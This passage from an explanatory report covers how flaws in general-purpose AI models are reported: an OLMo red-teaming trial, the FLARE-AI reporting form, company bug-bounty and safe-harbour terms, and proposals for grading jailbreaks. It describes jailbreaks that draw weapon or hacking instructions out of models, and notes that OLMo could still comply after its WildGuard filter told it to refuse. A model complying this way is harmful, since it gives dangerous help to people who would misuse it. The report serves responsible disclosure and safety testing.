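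This standard frustrated people used to reporting vulnerabilities, where one working example is usually enough. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when the $50 jailbreak awards ended. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350 in total. The panel believed he would have given up without the early $50 awards.

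The panel's standard works well for invented court cases, where the main concern is how often the model makes them up, but less well for jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt reliably produces dangerous instructions, anyone can copy it, and it hardly matters that the model refuses most others. A better test for a jailbreak is whether the same prompt keeps working. McGregor and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that companies look mainly for systematic failures but still recognise single examples, within limits.

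Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. In response, the panel changed the model card to say OLMo was not meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this makes harm by responsible users much less likely, but that seems optimistic. A lawyer using a chatbot built on OLMo would probably never see the card, though the chatbot's developer might. Judging a model by its maker's claims also lets the maker remove a flaw by promising less. Doing so is harder under the definition in *FLARE-AI*, which includes unwritten policies.

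McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could also list the uses they support and treat everything else as unsupported. If developers list only forbidden uses, someone has to discover each danger before it goes on the list.

Judging each report took a lot of work, which McGregor and colleagues compare to a small peer review. Some reports required a lawyer or knowledge of chemistry, and whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or on local law. The panel also found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter, WildGuard, more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still comply. Many reports therefore reflected how the two programs worked together, which participants couldn't see.

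### FLARE-AI and its eight steps

Several people who had worked on the trial helped build FLARE-AI, a free online form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system, released on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine offered a way to make a flaw public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

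Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms in summer 2025, and Anthropic has since moved its vulnerability reports to another programme.

They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the companies wanted details such as the model's version, the country, and whether the reporter had used a website or a programming interface (API). The compromise was a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, many of which appear only when relevant.

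The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow, so she doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods if the flaw involves no attacker. In the second step, she identifies the affected system and can give her contact details. Later questions cover the harm, the evidence, any policy the behaviour may breach and her plans to publish. She rates severity for individuals and for society separately, because subtle misinformation may harm a country much more than it harms any one reader. In the eighth step, she downloads the report and chooses who should receive it from a list with the likely recipients already selected.

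Child sexual abuse material needs special treatment because possessing it can be a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who saves an image as evidence may commit an offence. Only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI stops the normal report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Some child safety experts had suggested also accepting a separate report that named the model and the type of problem without including the material. That would have made the developer more likely to learn of the flaw, although even a written description can be risky if it is too detailed.

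FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so unlike the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, it has no large collection that a thief might steal. But when a report goes to a dozen organisations, carelessness at any one of them could expose it.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

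### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose that Ines, the programmer from the dental example, asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give her daughter, who weighs 33 pounds, or 15 kilograms. The chatbot reads the weight as 33 kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the correct dose. Ines repeats the question 100 times on each of three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gets the wrong dose four, six and nine times. (The flaw is invented.)

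She now needs three channels. OpenAI's safety bounty might accept her report, because OpenAI considers flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy, but only case by case. Otherwise she can use OpenAI's general form for reporting content. Anthropic excludes harmful and false answers from its security bounty and gives an email address for safety problems. In its older *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic gives a different address and asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately.

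Ines would report the problem to Google using the feedback button beside the answer. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button records details Google's safety staff need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version. That is sensible, since Ines might not know the version. But each button is attached to a single answer, so it is poorly suited to reporting nine errors in 100 tries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it and received no acknowledgement.

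Unless Ines mentions it, none of the three companies will know that the others have the same problem. With FLARE-AI, she could put all 300 results in one report. Nobody has been harmed yet and an attacker would have little use for the flaw, so the form would treat it as a hazard. She could select all three companies and a public database as recipients. While the system remains a demonstration, she might have to send the file to some of them herself, and a company could still insist on its own form. But each company would see the same evidence and could look for a common cause.

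She could also warn the public within days, since parents need the information and criminals gain nothing from it. If the same jailbreak instead made all three models produce instructions for a weapon, she should tell all three companies on the same day, agree with them on one embargo and never publish the prompts.

### What the companies promise to testers

Ines only asked ordinary questions, but a tester looking for dangerous answers has to make requests that, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, breach the companies' usage policies. Laws like Portugal's exemption don't stop a company from closing the tester's account or suing her. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a paper with 34 authors, Longpre and Appel (2025) therefore asked developers themselves to protect independent researchers.

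Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its rules, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Under the same rules, jailbreaks don't qualify for the bounty, but Anthropic invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who tests the model to find jailbreaks to report. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could keep it and still close a researcher's account.

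OpenAI's bounty rules were clearer on this point in 2024, when they explicitly extended the company's safe harbour to model-behaviour research that followed its policy. The company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. Anyone testing model behaviour would be wise to ask whether the 2024 promise still applies.

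Brown and Jaycox write that Google instead makes exceptions to its rules on prohibited uses of AI for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and that journalists, academics and security researchers can rely on these exceptions. In one respect this is better than a promise not to sue, because a tester who qualifies has not broken the rules. But she has no assurance about what Google will do if it decides that she doesn't qualify.

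A company could remove much of this uncertainty by adopting a standard clause. HackerOne offers one safe harbour for security research and another for research on AI systems. *Safe Harbor*, a model clause from the disclose.io project, also exempts research from any terms of service that would interfere with it. But someone who really wants instructions for a weapon can also claim to be testing the safeguards. Companies could reasonably ask testers to register first or to report dangerous answers promptly, as Portugal does for intrusions.

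Anthropic vets people in advance for its most sensitive tests. Those it accepts get free access to a test version of the model, so they don't have to risk their own accounts. In return, they must agree to secrecy, according to a comparison of the main programmes.

| Programme | Flaws it accepts | Who can take part | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bounty | Vulnerabilities in its systems and code | Anyone who meets the rules | Findings, after Anthropic's written confirmation |
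| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No jailbreaks without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's channel for Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking | Anyone, without payment | Findings, after coordinating the timing |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Jailbreaks concerning biological risks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No findings without consent |
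| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | Anyone who meets the rules | Findings, after reasonable notice |

### Why the companies limit reports

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and the number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited. The first reason is convincing if the model merely swears at the person who asked it to, but much weaker if it explains how to make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. Duplicates are a real problem, as the flood of $50 claims in the OLMo trial showed, but they are mainly a reason not to pay for every jailbreak. Google could still acknowledge reports of serious ones. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying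 that a reward programme isn't the right format for problems with content.

OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine. It runs private programmes for more serious harms. It requires people to apply to its biological bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object strongly to these agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, but forbids participants to disclose even repaired ones without consent. Secrecy after a repair can be reasonable, because the same prompts may still work on another company's model or on released weights that nobody can recall. That justifies withholding the prompts from the public, but not hiding the flaw from governments or the other affected companies. Barton-Cooper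 and Gleave would let researchers warn those companies and governments, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave test models themselves, so they would benefit from these changes, but so would users of the other companies' models.

They go slightly too far in writing that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to report a jailbreak about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for such reports. But the complaint is fair about other companies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known risk could help people sue them. They show that companies worry about liability, but not that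 this worry is why reports go unanswered.

Anthropic's security bounty also holds outsiders to a stricter rule than Anthropic follows itself. Anthropic normally publishes the flaws it finds in other people's software after a deadline, but an outsider who finds a flaw in Anthropic's systems must wait for written confirmation before publishing, and the rules set no date by which Anthropic must give it. Google's approach is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Brown and Jaycox ask for reasonable notice and sum up their position as "we buy bugs, not silence".

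### Who should grade a jailbreak

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as less serious, since a serious one is bad publicity. The lack of a common standard became a practical problem in 2026, when the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale.

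In its draft, Anthropic gives jailbreaks that help with hacking a grade from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw before anyone knew about it would score higher than one that reveals the same flaw today, when ordinary scanners detect it. Anthropic can raise the calculated grade but not lower it, and one reason to raise it is that no fix will be available soon.

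A published scale makes it harder for a company to dismiss a serious report without explanation. However, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets a lower score for ease of discovery than the same jailbreak posted online. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to act, but a low grade could mislead the public if somebody else finds the jailbreak the next day. The companies would also still apply the scale to their own models.

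Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading. It would accept reports all year, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, set a limited embargo and pay finders with money from the companies. Carnegie Mellon University notes that recent US federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of the reporting chain.

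A clearinghouse would suit flaws that several companies share, and it could publish how long each company takes to respond. But it would hold a collection of the most dangerous jailbreaks, so it would need better protection than a volunteer organisation can usually afford. It also couldn't stop a company from closing the account of someone who reported a flaw, so testers would still need companies to promise not to close their accounts or sue them.
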